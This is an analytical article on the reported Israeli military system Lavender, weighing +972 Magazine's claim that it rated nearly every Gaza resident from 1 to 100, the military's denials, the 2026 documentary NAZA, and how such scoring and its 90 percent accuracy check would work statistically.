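# The claim that Lavender scored nearly every Gaza resident from 1 to 100 as a militant

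## What the April 2024 report said and who its sources were

Lavender is an Israeli military system for handling intelligence on people in the Gaza Strip. The public first heard of it on 3 April 2024 from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Citing intelligence officers, Abraham wrote that Lavender rates "almost every single person in Gaza" on a scale from 1 to 100, according to how likely the person is to be a militant. In the sentence before, he wrote slightly more modestly that the software analyses information the army collects through mass surveillance on "most of the 2.3 million residents" of the territory. The Israeli military disputes the account and told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database", according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

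On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting 240. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded with an air campaign and then a ground invasion. Gaza's health ministry put the Palestinian death toll at about 15,000 in the first six weeks of the war. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that governed Gaza, ran ministries, a police force and a civil defence service as well as a military wing. Palestinian Islamic Jihad (PIJ) is a smaller armed group. An "operative" is a member of either group's military wing, though Abraham's sources disagreed on where membership begins.

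+972 Magazine publishes in English and its sister site, Local Call, in Hebrew. Palestinian and Israeli journalists work together on both, and Abraham has long criticized the Israeli military. He gave the officers' testimony to the Guardian before publication, and the Guardian ran its own account, McKernan and Davies's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024), the same day. Both articles draw on the same six officers, so they count as one piece of evidence.

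### Why the army wanted a long list

In earlier wars, a "human target" meant a senior commander whom the military's lawyers allowed the air force to bomb at home, even with civilians in the house. In The New Yorker's *Inside Israel’s Bombing Campaign in Gaza* (2024), an interview from later that April, Abraham said intelligence staff had to confirm that each target belonged to a military wing and find out where they lived, how they communicated, and when they were at home. Staff could do this by hand for a few dozen names.

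The sources said that after 7 October the army declared every operative a human target, regardless of rank. That meant tens of thousands of people. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. told him that "we didn't know who the junior operatives were" because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

### From a rating to a bomb

Lavender, as the sources described it, finds new suspects by comparing people with old ones. It starts from training data, the records of people whom the army already takes to be operatives. From these it extracts features, meaning recorded characteristics such as a pattern of communication, and it looks for the same features in the general population. A person with several of them receives a high rating. The cutoff is the rating above which the program marks someone as a potential target, and officers decide where it lies. (The article's more vivid examples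 of features, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, come from a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit. They do not come from the six officers.)

For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was only an auxiliary tool. After an internal check of its accuracy on a sample, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining why the program had marked someone or the raw intelligence behind the mark. For junior suspects, the only remaining check was whether the target was male. Neither military wing has women in its ranks, so officers treated a marked woman as an error by the machine.

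B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and did dozens every day, and that it does not take long to tell whether a voice is male or female. He described himself as having "zero added value as a human". Checking the voice can catch a woman but not a civilian man, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes involved civilian men. In these cases, he said, an operative had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some random man, and the air force bombed the new holder at home with his family.

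+972 Magazine described the protocol for junior suspects as checking only that the target was male. Abraham was more careful when he spoke to The New Yorker, saying that the rule applied in "certain areas of the I.D.F." and that some lower-ranking officers found it so outrageous that they defied it and checked a little more.

After the check, the army looked for the person's home. Surveillance systems linked residents to family houses, and tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", alerted a targeting officer when a marked person entered theirs. At first the army put "several thousand" people into these programs, including members of Hamas's Nukhba special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said that within weeks the programs were tracking everyone Lavender had marked. Another recalled adding about 1,200 targets "totally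 of my own accord" on a day when the number of attacks had fallen.

Another program then estimated how many civilians a strike would kill. According to the full text of the article, which Green Social Thought also published, the program started with the number of people who lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly fled. If half the neighbourhood had supposedly fled, a house of ten people counted as five. To save time, nobody watched the house to check who was there.

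The air force used unguided bombs against junior suspects, which bring down the whole building, and hours could pass between the alert and the strike. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved to another house with his family by the time the bomb fell at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building that was bombed. The army dropped its usual follow-up after strikes on junior suspects, so the officers did not know whether the target had died. It is impossible to work out from their accounts how many of the people Lavender marked were attacked or killed.

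### The cutoff and the 37,000

The best-known number in the article, 37,000, is the maximum number of people marked. B. said the system reached it "at its peak" and that the numbers "changed all the time", depending on where the army set the threshold. McKernan and Davies also wrote that the program identified 37,000 potential targets "at one stage". If every part of the account is true, Lavender rated nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and marked at most about 1.6 percent of them.

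Officers lowered the cutoff because their superiors wanted more targets. B. said that on a day without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold." He said the pressure was constant and that "they really shouted at us."

The list also grew when the army broadened its definition of an operative. B. remembered that during such periods the machine "started bringing us all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". Lowering the cutoff adds people who resemble operatives less closely, while broadening the definition changes the group they are compared with and can do so before anyone sets a cutoff. A source who had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender objected that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. He said this made the program more likely to pick out civilians with similar patterns of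 communication.

### Who spoke, and what each claim rests on

All six officers spoke anonymously, and Abraham told The New Yorker that they would go to prison if he revealed who they were. The army had drafted them after 7 October, and they served in the intelligence directorate, one at a more senior level than the rest. All had hands-on experience with "programs like Lavender", which may not mean that all six had used Lavender itself. Abraham refers to five of them by the letters A. to E. and credits many other remarks to "one source" or "another source", who may be the sixth officer or one of the five. He gives the number of sources for only some claims.

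| Claim | Backing in the article |
|---|---|
| Lavender played a central role in the bombing | Six officers |
| It marked some 37,000 people | Four sources |
| The air force used only unguided bombs on marked junior suspects | Three sources |
| The army bombed a family home while the target was elsewhere | Three sources |
| Officers could kill 15 or 20 civilians per junior suspect | Two sources, one for each figure |
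| The human check took about 20 seconds | One source, B. |
| Officers used a lower cutoff on days without targets | One source, B. |
| The training data included civil defence workers | One source, who worked with the team that trained Lavender |
| Almost everyone in Gaza has a rating from 1 to 100 | "Sources", with no number |
| The software analyses data on most residents | No attribution |

The report's support for the rating claim is weak. Abraham shows no document for it, and no officer mentions a scale of 1 to 100 in the direct quotations. The closest is B.'s remark about a lower threshold, but the words that tie the threshold to a "feature rating" are in square brackets, which means that Abraham or an editor supplied them. Because a threshold implies something to measure against it, B.'s testimony is still fair evidence that Lavender produced some kind of graded score and that officers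 could move the cutoff. It does not settle whether the scale ran to 100, and it provides little evidence of how many people had a score.

Most of these officers were also in a poor position to know that number. Someone in a target room deals with the people the program has marked, and presumably has little reason to look at the millions below the cutoff. The source who worked with the training team is the most likely to have known how many people were rated, but Abraham does not say whether that source was among those who described the ratings.

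The male-only check is weak evidence of how widely the program scored people. If women were among those marked, the program probably wasn't limited to men already under suspicion. But B. made his check by voice, and hearing a woman might only have meant that a marked man's phone had changed hands. Taken literally, "almost every single person" would also include small children, and the article doesn't explain what features the program could have found in them.

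In *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, a later +972 Magazine podcast interview, Abraham said that when he has only testimony he wants at least three sources for a big claim, and often four or five. If he followed that practice here, at least three officers described the ratings, but he did not specifically say that he had. In the same interview he repeated that Lavender had rated each of more than two million people, but he did not mention the 1-to-100 scale.

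Israeli law required him to submit the article to the military censor and forbids outlets to disclose what the censor removes. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a vague passage reflects thin sourcing or a deletion.

The civilian casualty allowance is better supported, although the original article had only two sources for it. B. said that the figure was 15 in the first week, then dropped to five, then rose again, while A., who worked in a target operation room, said it was 20 for most of his service. They may have been describing different weeks or different rooms. Kingsley and colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, published in the New York Times in December 2024. They found that the military had allowed officers to endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. This supports the upper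 figure, but it isn't evidence that Lavender rated every resident, because an army could have such rules with or without those ratings.

A smaller discrepancy is over who described the 20-second check. +972 Magazine attributes both the 20-second figure and the remark that the machine "did it coldly" to B. *'The Machine Did It Coldly'*, the print version of McKernan and Davies's article in The Guardian, attributes the figure to "another Lavender user". Either B. stands for two people or the Guardian counted one person twice. Either way, a single officer supplied the figure.

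The officers disagree more seriously about how long the mass strikes on junior suspects lasted. E. said that they took place only in the first week or two of the war, and that the army stopped them mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. But other sources said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said that it began tracking everyone on those lists later, around the time the ground brigades entered Gaza. If E. is right, the strikes were ending just as the army began to rely on the program, and far fewer of them could have followed automatically from Lavender marking someone, which would weaken the claim that its output decided strikes. No one else in the article gives so short a period, and Abraham evidently believed the other sources, since he told The New Yorker that the practice was extremely prevalent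 in the first two months.

The sources also had no common grievance. B. said he had "much more trust in a statistical mechanism" than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and another officer defended accepting the machine's margin of error for junior suspects because there was no time to investigate each one. According to GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, Abraham told a journalism festival in 2025 that some of his military sources are whistleblowers who feel that they took part in crimes, and others see nothing wrong with what they did. Because people with such different views describe the same shortcut, their description is less likely to come from a wish to discredit the army.

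Abraham has since interviewed many more soldiers. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) introduces a documentary of the same name, a Hebrew military acronym for the civilians a strike is expected to kill. The two directors based the film on conversations with 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Some of the testimony had already appeared in Abraham's investigative articles, but the directors do not identify which, so the 24 may include some or all of the original six.

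## What the Israeli military denied, in 2024 and in 2026

The Israeli military does not deny that Lavender exists or that its analysts use it. On 7 April 2024, four days after Abraham's article came out, the IDF spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets (UPI, 2024). The dispute is over what the program produces and how far officers relied on it.

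The military's main answer that week was a statement to the Guardian. The IDF put the full text on its website, and The Washington Times (2024) quoted it on 3 April.

### The 2024 statement, clause by clause

The military denied using any AI program that picks out militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This contradicts the rating claim outright. A number from 1 to 100 for how likely someone is to be a militant is a prediction of exactly that kind, and it remains one even if a person checks it afterwards. If the denial is true in its ordinary sense, Abraham's sources were wrong about the basic function of the program. (A lecture by a Unit 8200 officer known as "Col. Yoav" sits badly with the denial.)

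The military's wording may allow both accounts to be true. An army could score people without machine learning, for example by counting how many intelligence sources connect each person with Hamas, and then maintain that the score was neither AI nor a prediction. This explanation is only a guess, and the military has not offered it.

The military called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said that it yields current "layers of information" about operatives in terrorist groups. This counters the claim that Lavender finds new suspects, because a database in the usual sense only stores and links what the army has already collected about people. A database about operatives also has no obvious need to include nearly every resident of Gaza, but the military's statement gave no headcount and did not mention a scale of 1 to 100, a cutoff or the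 figure of 37,000. The military rejected any "policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes", but that denial concerns strikes and leaves open how many people the program marked.

The military added that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives "eligible to attack". Abraham had written only that the army let officers treat Lavender's output almost as if it confirmed who was an operative. Both accounts could be accurate, because officers in a hurry can use a database as a target list even if it is not officially one.

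In response to the officers' account of the 20-second check, the military cited directives that require analysts to examine each case independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law and the army's own further restrictions. Checking whether the target was male would not meet that requirement. If the military stated its rule accurately and the officers accurately described what they did, someone with authority must have waived the rule or allowed it to lapse. Neither side has published an order to that effect.

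The clause on civilian casualties is harder to reconcile with the officers' testimony. The military wrote that its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each target, and that it does not make such assessments "categorically". The officers described a standing allowance of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect, and the New York Times later supported the higher figure. That allowance looks like a categorical judgement, but the military could still have assessed each target individually within it.

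On other points the military defended its conduct without disputing the facts. It wrote that any member of an organized armed group is a lawful target, which is a legal justification for attacking junior operatives. It also wrote that this policy had not changed during the war, although the officers remembered that after 7 October the army sharply changed whom it would bomb at home. The military wrote that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries and that its aircraft calculate a release point to make them precise. It said that the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided, which could be true even if the air force used only unguided bombs on junior suspects.

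In a separate statement to +972 Magazine, the military described the programs as "auxiliary tools" that help officers incriminate targets, which here means establishing that the army may attack them. This description ties the software more closely to the decision than "simply a database" does, but the difference is small, because the statement to the Guardian also called the military's information systems tools for analysts "in the target identification process".

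### The longer explanation

In June 2024 the military published *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, which sets out its case in more detail. The IDF (2024) updated the page on 19 October 2026 without marking the changes, so the present wording indicates its current position but may differ from what it wrote in 2024.

According to this account, every intelligence officer must follow a standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate. A trained human analyst must identify each target, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then consults other professionals and decides whether to strike. Analysts may use software to bring together intercepted communications, satellite images, captured documents and reports from human sources, but they may not rely on the software alone. The military argues that using the software makes mistakes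 less likely, because an analyst who can see all the relevant intelligence is better informed than one who has to search for it by hand.

On the page, the military acknowledges a tool that recommends buildings but not one that recommends people. It says that Habsora, or "the Gospel", suggests to analysts which buildings and other physical objects are more likely to have a link to an armed group. It says only that the Lavender database organizes and connects "data points relating to operatives".

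In its description of Lavender, the military writes that a person's inclusion in the database "cannot be solely relied upon" to identify him as a terrorist whom it may target. This implies that inclusion is some evidence against him, which it could hardly be if the database included nearly everyone in Gaza. If the description is accurate, the database covers a selected group. But the military does not explain how people are selected, and Abraham's sources say the rating happens at that step. A program could score the whole population and add only the people with the highest scores to the database that analysts see.

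In April 2024, the Israeli military flatly denied having an AI system that tries to predict who is a terrorist. That denial is missing from its current page, where the military instead rejects the claim that its systems "autonomously select strike targets". This is easier to deny because Abraham never reported it. He reported that a human approved every target, however briefly.

### An attempt to reconcile the two accounts

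The war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott wrote that both sides could be largely right in *Expedient or Reckless?*, an April 2024 article for the law blog Opinio Juris. He argued that the military was describing what the tools are for and how targeting is supposed to work, while the officers were describing what people did with the tools in the first weeks of the war. He also noted that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second check.

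This works well for the clauses about target lists and independent examination, but not for the denial of prediction. Elliott took a "layer" to be something like a map or a diagram of connections, which the program fills with people who match attributes that humans have chosen. He called this supervised classification, in which people tell the machine what a Hamas member looks like in the data and it finds others who fit. But a system that does this identifies suspected operatives, and the military said it had no such system. Elliott wrote that the parties agree on what the tools do, but they disagree on this point.

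Elliott supported the charge of haste with figures from the air force, which announced 800 targets in the first 20 hours of the campaign and 3,600 after 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He guessed that about ten military lawyers were available to review targets at any one time and thought careful review at that pace implausible. If each lawyer worked alone, they would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is hurried but far longer than 20 seconds. The figures are evidence of a rushed campaign but weak evidence about Lavender, because they cover only the first four days, when the officers say it was still an auxiliary tool, and presumably include many buildings and rocket sites.

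A former military lawyer named Cox objected in the comments below the article. He wrote that an army at war cannot have a lawyer review every file and does not need to, and that intelligence and operations staff should work closely together, whereas Elliott wanted a firewall between them. He also faulted Elliott for trusting unnamed sources, and thought the same facts could describe an army using technology to comply with the law. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops on the ground in Gaza on 8 October, so few of the early strikes could have been urgent enough to excuse a shortened check. Cox is more convincing about lawyers, but he did not address the officers' complaint about analysts who did not look at the intelligence behind a mark.

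Nobody outside the military can settle the question by examining Lavender. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a mid-2024 commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, made this point, and Sylvia (2025) wrote that the IDF had still not allowed access to its systems.

### *NAZA* and what it adds

The dispute revived on 10 September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary *NAZA* premiered at the Venice Film Festival, where it later won the Special Jury Prize. The film consists almost entirely of interviews on Tel Aviv rooftops at night, with the speakers' faces in darkness and their voices altered, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026). The 24 interviewees describe how the army finds targets and sets the number of civilian deaths it will accept from each proposed strike.

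The film covers Lavender and "Where's Daddy?", the program that alerted officers when a marked person came home. The Irish Times' *Naza review* (2026) found the sections on "Where's Daddy?" the most disturbing. More broadly, the film claims that the army used AI to select targets and knowingly permitted high civilian casualties, according to Shapiro (2026) in the Jewish Chronicle article *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*. One interviewee alleged that commanders had approved a strike they expected to kill around 500 civilians.

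Shapiro does not mention a rating from 1 to 100 or say that it covered nearly everyone in Gaza, and the military has not answered any such claim about the film. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the military denied that AI had autonomously generated tens of thousands of human targets whom the army then struck. That number is on the scale of the 37,000 people marked and far below the 2.3 million whom Lavender supposedly rated. So the film appears to add testimony about targets and strikes, but it is not a second source for the rating claim. Its 24 witnesses may not be new.

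Some of the interviewees may know how Lavender works, since Abraham and Szor describe them in the festival's synopsis as the people who "designed and operated" the systems. A designer, unlike most of the officers from 2024, would probably know how many people the program rated.

### The military's case in 2026

The IDF categorically rejected the film's allegations on 11 September. It said that only human personnel select and approve strikes. It also objected that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had ever served in the army.

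A fuller argument came on 24 September from an unnamed military official, in i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official divided targeting into seven stages:

1. Analysts gather intelligence and compare sources.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies the material and decides whether to designate a target.
3. Planners from outside intelligence choose the munition, the timing and the intended effect.
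4. Independent legal advisers assess the plan and may impose conditions or send it back.
5. An operational commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, then approves, restricts or rejects the strike.
6. Staff check further surveillance or intelligence just before the strike, and may change or cancel it.
7. A separate unit reviews the results.

The official said that all the interviewees had served in the first stage and had no access to the others. An analyst might record a high estimate of civilian deaths and assume that the strike went ahead on that basis, without knowing that planners had since chosen a smaller weapon or a different hour, or had learned that the residents had left. Yonah Jeremy Bob reported in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* that the air force had sometimes diverted missiles in flight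 when civilians appeared.

This is the military's best argument, because an intelligence output is not a strike order. Even if Lavender marked 37,000 people, no one can tell from that number alone how many of them a commander approved for attack. An analyst who marks names may not learn which ones someone later rejected.

The argument does not refute the rating claim, however. Any scoring by Lavender would happen in the first stage. If the official was right that the interviewees worked at that stage, their account of the software is more credible, though their account of the strikes is less so.

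The official's list also does not refute the 2024 testimony about strikes. One of those officers worked in a target operation room, and several described later parts of the process. They said that the army did not watch a house before bombing it and that it stopped following up after strikes on junior suspects, which directly contradicts the sixth and seventh stages. The list describes the full procedure, but the officers' complaint was that the army had cut it short for one class of target during one period.

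On 1 October the military issued a detailed rebuttal, ten pages long according to Mottram (2026), in *NAZA review*. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, listed its seven main points for the Israeli news site Ynet. Two of them are that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike" and that Lavender is a database that assists analysts, not a database of approved targets. None of the seven repeats the military's 2024 denial that any AI system tries to predict who is a terrorist.

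The military also said it does examine the aftermath of strikes and had reviewed hundreds of incidents. That is hard to weigh against the officers' account. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours alone, so hundreds of reviews could still leave many strikes unreviewed.

The two sides may disagree less about the casualty allowance than it seems. The military denied that its directives had ever automatically authorized endangering a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. The official who spoke to i24NEWS thought the interviewee had probably confused such an allowance with an authorization threshold, above which a more senior commander has to approve the strike. If so, the numbers existed, and the dispute is over what they meant. For an officer approving a strike below the threshold, the difference could be slight in practice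 unless someone still assessed each strike on its merits. The military says each strike was assessed this way, but the officers quoted in 2024 say this barely happened for junior suspects.

### The dispute over the witnesses

The military's criticisms of the witnesses are hard to reconcile. On 11 September it said that nobody could establish whether they had served in the IDF. Less than two weeks later its official said which stage of targeting all of them had served in. By 1 October it was making a milder claim, that the interviewees "usually" referred to limited, initial stages. That claim is the easiest of the three to defend, because one can judge what people describe without knowing who they are.

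The Guardian, which produced the film, replied the same day that some of the interviewees had taken part in the final authorization of strikes. If this is true, the claim that they all worked in the first stage is false. ICS's *Venice 2026 review* (2026) also casts doubt on that claim, since it describes the interviewees as including drone operators and former operatives on the ground as well as intelligence officers. But the interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check any of this, and it is unclear whether the people who authorized strikes are the same people who talk about Lavender.

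The military's complaint about procedure is stronger. It said that the filmmakers had not put their allegations to it before release and had refused its request for a copy afterwards. Its rebuttal therefore relied on a representative who had attended a public screening, press reports and the directors' remarks. It also objected that the film gives no targets, dates or locations for the strikes it describes, which makes them impossible to investigate. Such details might expose a source, but the testimony is weaker evidence without them. In 2024, by contrast, the Guardian sent the military questions and published its answer.

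The reaction in Israel gave the witnesses more reason to stay anonymous. Columbia Journalism Review reported that the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, promised to look into legal action against the film and "those involved in it". Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu proposed revoking the citizenship of anyone who defames soldiers, and crowds gathered outside the Szor family's home.

Few people had seen the film at that point. The Guardian planned to stream it free from November (Ben-David, 2026, *Naza documentary to air free online next month*), but the date later moved to 7 December (C21Media, 2026, *The Guardian to release Gaza doc for free on website*). The film went online that day (Kaufman, 2026, *Will the Free Digital Release of "NAZA" Help or Hurt Its Reach?*), so the military can now answer the testimony from the film itself.

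## How such a score would work and what outside evidence supports it

Before the war, two officers of Unit 8200 publicly described programs much like Lavender, one in a book and the other in a lecture, though neither used the name. Their accounts do not depend on Abraham's six sources, and neither man wanted to embarrass the army.

### The commander's book

A brigadier general published *The Human-Machine Team* (2021) in English under the initials Y.S. +972 Magazine identified him as the commander of Unit 8200, citing five sources in the unit. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Transforming Israeli Intelligence Collection* (Siman-Tov, 2022) had already credited "the commander of Unit 8200" with the view that machines have no ethics and cannot think outside the box, in a passage that appears almost word for word in the book's opening pages. *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed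 It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, named him as Yossi Sariel. He wrote the book during a sabbatical in Washington, before he took command in February 2021, so it is better evidence of what he wanted the unit to build than of what it already had.

One of his case studies is a "targets machine". Analysts gather many kinds of data, organize it for a machine to process, and build a model around known targets. They test the model on data it has not seen, where he writes that a "70% or 80% match is good enough". They then adjust the weight of each feature and use the model to find new targets. The model can use a few strong features from classified sources or hundreds of weak ones, and preferably both. His examples of weak features are being in a WhatsApp group with a Hezbollah member, getting a new phone every few months and often changing address.

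+972 Magazine read too much into the passage when it presented these as features that raise an individual's rating. The case study is about Hezbollah in Lebanon, and the machine suggests places where the group may have hidden rocket launchers. Y.S. does not describe rating people there, let alone in Gaza.

His next case study is closer to Lavender. It concerns attackers who act alone, often on impulse, so intelligence agencies have little reason to watch them. Humans supply the characteristics of past attackers, humans and machine build a profile together, the machine searches the data for specific suspects, and humans decide what to do about them. Y.S. claims this helped prevent tens of attacks every month. If so, Israeli intelligence was already, before 2021, picking out individuals by their resemblance to known attackers. He does not say how many people the machine examined or mention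 a scoring scale.

### The lecture by "Col. Yoav"

The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, whom the army identifies only as "Col. Yoav", said in a February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University's AI Week that the unit had used AI during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads. Ynetnews, Israel Defense and other Israeli outlets covered the lecture at the time. The Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying that the unit takes "original subgroups", works out their close circle of personal connections, calculates relevant features and ranks the results. He said the new methods had helped produce 200 new targets in about ten days, and that such work had sometimes taken almost a year.

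+972 Magazine later obtained footage of the lecture and the slides. The slides illustrate a program that uses data about existing Hamas operatives to identify their features, then rates other Palestinians by their similarity to them. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the colonel said. +972 Magazine's version adds "at which to attack a target" in square brackets, which marks those words as the journalist's. The colonel may have meant only the threshold for passing a name to an analyst, and he stressed that humans make the decisions.

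Even on that reading, the lecture is very hard to reconcile with the military's denial in April 2024 that it uses any system to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The colonel presented his tool as one "for finding new terrorists". Whether that tool was Lavender matters little, because the military denied using any such system. If both statements are read in their ordinary sense, they could both be true only if the military had stopped using the tool by then.

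The lecture is much weaker evidence about how many people the program examined. A program that produced 200 targets might have examined two million people or a few thousand, and the phrase "close circle" suggests that it began with the contacts of known operatives.

### Learning from a list of suspects

In September 2024 Human Rights Watch published a technical analysis that drew on both the lecture and the book. It identified the colonel's method as positive-unlabelled learning, which means training a program on some known members of a group and a large population whose membership is unknown. It believes that his tool was "either Lavender or another tool" built on the same technology. The organization had no access to Lavender, so the identification is an inference, though a reasonable one. If it is right, the program works roughly like this:

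1. Analysts build a table with a row for each person and a column for each feature, such as how often the person changes phones.
2. They label the people whom they already take to be operatives. Everyone else stays unlabelled, because the analysts do not know who among them is an operative.
3. The program looks for combinations of features that are more common among the labelled people than among the rest.
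4. It scores each unlabelled person by how closely he or she resembles the labelled group.
5. Analysts rank the scores and choose a cutoff.
6. They check some of the people above the cutoff by hand, to find out how often the program is right.

Elliott had called Lavender's method supervised classification, which normally requires confirmed examples of non-operatives as well as operatives. Armies seldom keep a list of confirmed non-operatives. If analysts treated everyone without a label as a non-operative, they would train the program to overlook the hidden operatives they want it to find. Human Rights Watch blurs the difference between unlabelled people and confirmed non-operatives when it describes the unlabelled data as "negative". It also writes that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork", which seems fair unless analysts check a decent sample by hand.

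### Why a score of 70 need not mean a 70 percent chance

The Washington Post calls Lavender's output a "percentage score", but nobody has explained publicly how the program calculates it. A score of 70 therefore may not mean that someone is 70 percent likely to be a militant.

The score might only be a percentile rank. Each point would then cover about 23,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, and 690,000 people would score above 70. Abraham's sources put the number of operatives in the tens of thousands, so the great majority of those 690,000 would be civilians. The 37,000 people whom Lavender marked at its peak would all have scores of 99 or 100.

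The score might also estimate the chance that a person has been labelled an operative rather than the chance that he is one. If 100 people have identical features, 40 of them are operatives, and the army has files on a quarter of all operatives, it would have labelled about ten of the 40. A program that learns to tell labelled people from unlabelled ones would then give each of the 100 a 10 percent chance, although the true chance that each is an operative is 40 percent.

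Analysts could correct this by dividing the result by the share of operatives they have on file. But they would have to know that share, and the senior officer B. said Israel didn't know who the junior operatives were. The correction also assumes the known operatives are typical of the unknown ones. A commander Israel has followed for years probably uses his phone differently from a new recruit.

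A score with these faults can still rank people sensibly, but an officer can't tell from it how many mistakes to expect at a given cutoff. He can learn that only by having someone check the people near that cutoff.

### Civil defence workers in the training data

The program's criteria for an operative come entirely from the people whom analysts label. According to the source who had worked with the training team, these people included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.

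Suppose the army trains the program on files about 1,000 fighters, and 5 percent of them often call a ministry switchboard, the same share as in the general population. Because these calls don't distinguish fighters from anyone else, the program gives them no weight. Analysts then add files on 200 civil defence workers, all of whom often call the switchboard. The calls now appear in 250 of the 1,200 files, or 21 percent, about four times the share in the population, so the program starts to count them towards a higher score. The scores of clerks and ambulance dispatchers go up even though their behaviour hasn't changed.

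+972 Magazine's sources also said that Lavender sometimes flagged a person who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. Better labels would not fix these mistakes. The program may have learned the right pattern but applied it to a record that mixed up two people.

### What the 90 percent check measured

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found the selections 90 percent accurate, and the army then approved Lavender's sweeping use. Because the sample included only people Lavender had selected, the figure measures its precision, the share of selected people who really are operatives. It does not show how many operatives Lavender missed.

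At 90 percent precision, 3,700 of the 37,000 marks were wrong. A sample of 300 would put the true precision between about 87 and 93 percent with 95 percent confidence, or between roughly 2,600 and 4,800 mistakes. So the sample was probably large enough if staff drew it fairly and judged it correctly.

Those 3,700 people would be only about one in 600 of the residents who were not operatives. A program can be right about nearly everyone in Gaza and still be wrong about a tenth of the people it marks, because there are so many more civilians than operatives. (If it had been wrong about a tenth of all civilians, it would have marked more than 220,000 of them.)

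A bigger problem is that it is unclear what counted as correct. +972 Magazine first describes the check as measuring a person's "affiliation with Hamas", but later treats the remaining 10 percent as the people who were not in its military wing. Many people worked for Hamas's government without being fighters. If, for example, 15 of every 90 people whom the checkers counted as correct were police officers or civil defence workers, precision for the military wing would be 75 percent, and 9,250 of the 37,000 would be wrong. If the checkers used the same loose definition as the program's trainers, the check would not have detected the training-data problem at all.

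Checking a person's affiliation also would not reveal who was carrying his phone on the night of the strike. B. thought phones passed to relatives or strangers caused most of Lavender's mistakes. The share of strikes aimed at the wrong man could therefore have been higher than 10 percent even if the check was sound.

The result also applied only to the cutoff in force at the time, and B. said officers lowered the cutoff when they ran short of targets. The table shows how precision might change with the cutoff. The middle row uses the reported 37,000 and 90 percent, and the other two rows are invented.

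| Cutoff | People marked | Wrongly marked | Precision | Wrong among those just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20,000 | 1,000 | 95% | |
| Middle | 37,000 | 3,700 | 90% | 2,700 of 17,000 (16%) |
| Low | 60,000 | 15,200 | 75% | 11,500 of 23,000 (50%) |

At the low cutoff, three in four of the people the program marks are still operatives, but half of those added by lowering the cutoff are not. An officer would turn to these people on a day without targets, since he has already gone through those with higher scores. One officer told +972 Magazine that even if you aren't sure the machine is right, "you know that statistically it's fine". In this example, he would be using an average of 90 percent to justify strikes on people who had only a 50 percent chance of being operatives.

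### What the Washington Post added

Three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender lists potential militants and scores each person on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. This is the best later evidence that the score exists, but it may not be independent, because the three are anonymous and may include some of Abraham's six sources. They said that sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing addresses and phone numbers could raise a score. These examples closely match those in Sariel's book. They also mentioned people whose names appear in Hamas files, which the book does not.

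The Post dates the program to 2020, but +972 Magazine wrote that the army developed it for the current war. The earlier date fits the colonel's account of a system that Unit 8200 first used in May 2021, if he meant the same system.

Dwoskin's sources also support part of the claim that Lavender's output decided strikes. Two people said the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a prediction from Lavender, and reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained personnel in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction at all. Another person said that at certain times analysts had to confirm only that the target was male. But the Post also reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel could take from three minutes to five hours. Practice evidently varied widely, and B.'s 20 seconds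 was probably one of the hastier checks.

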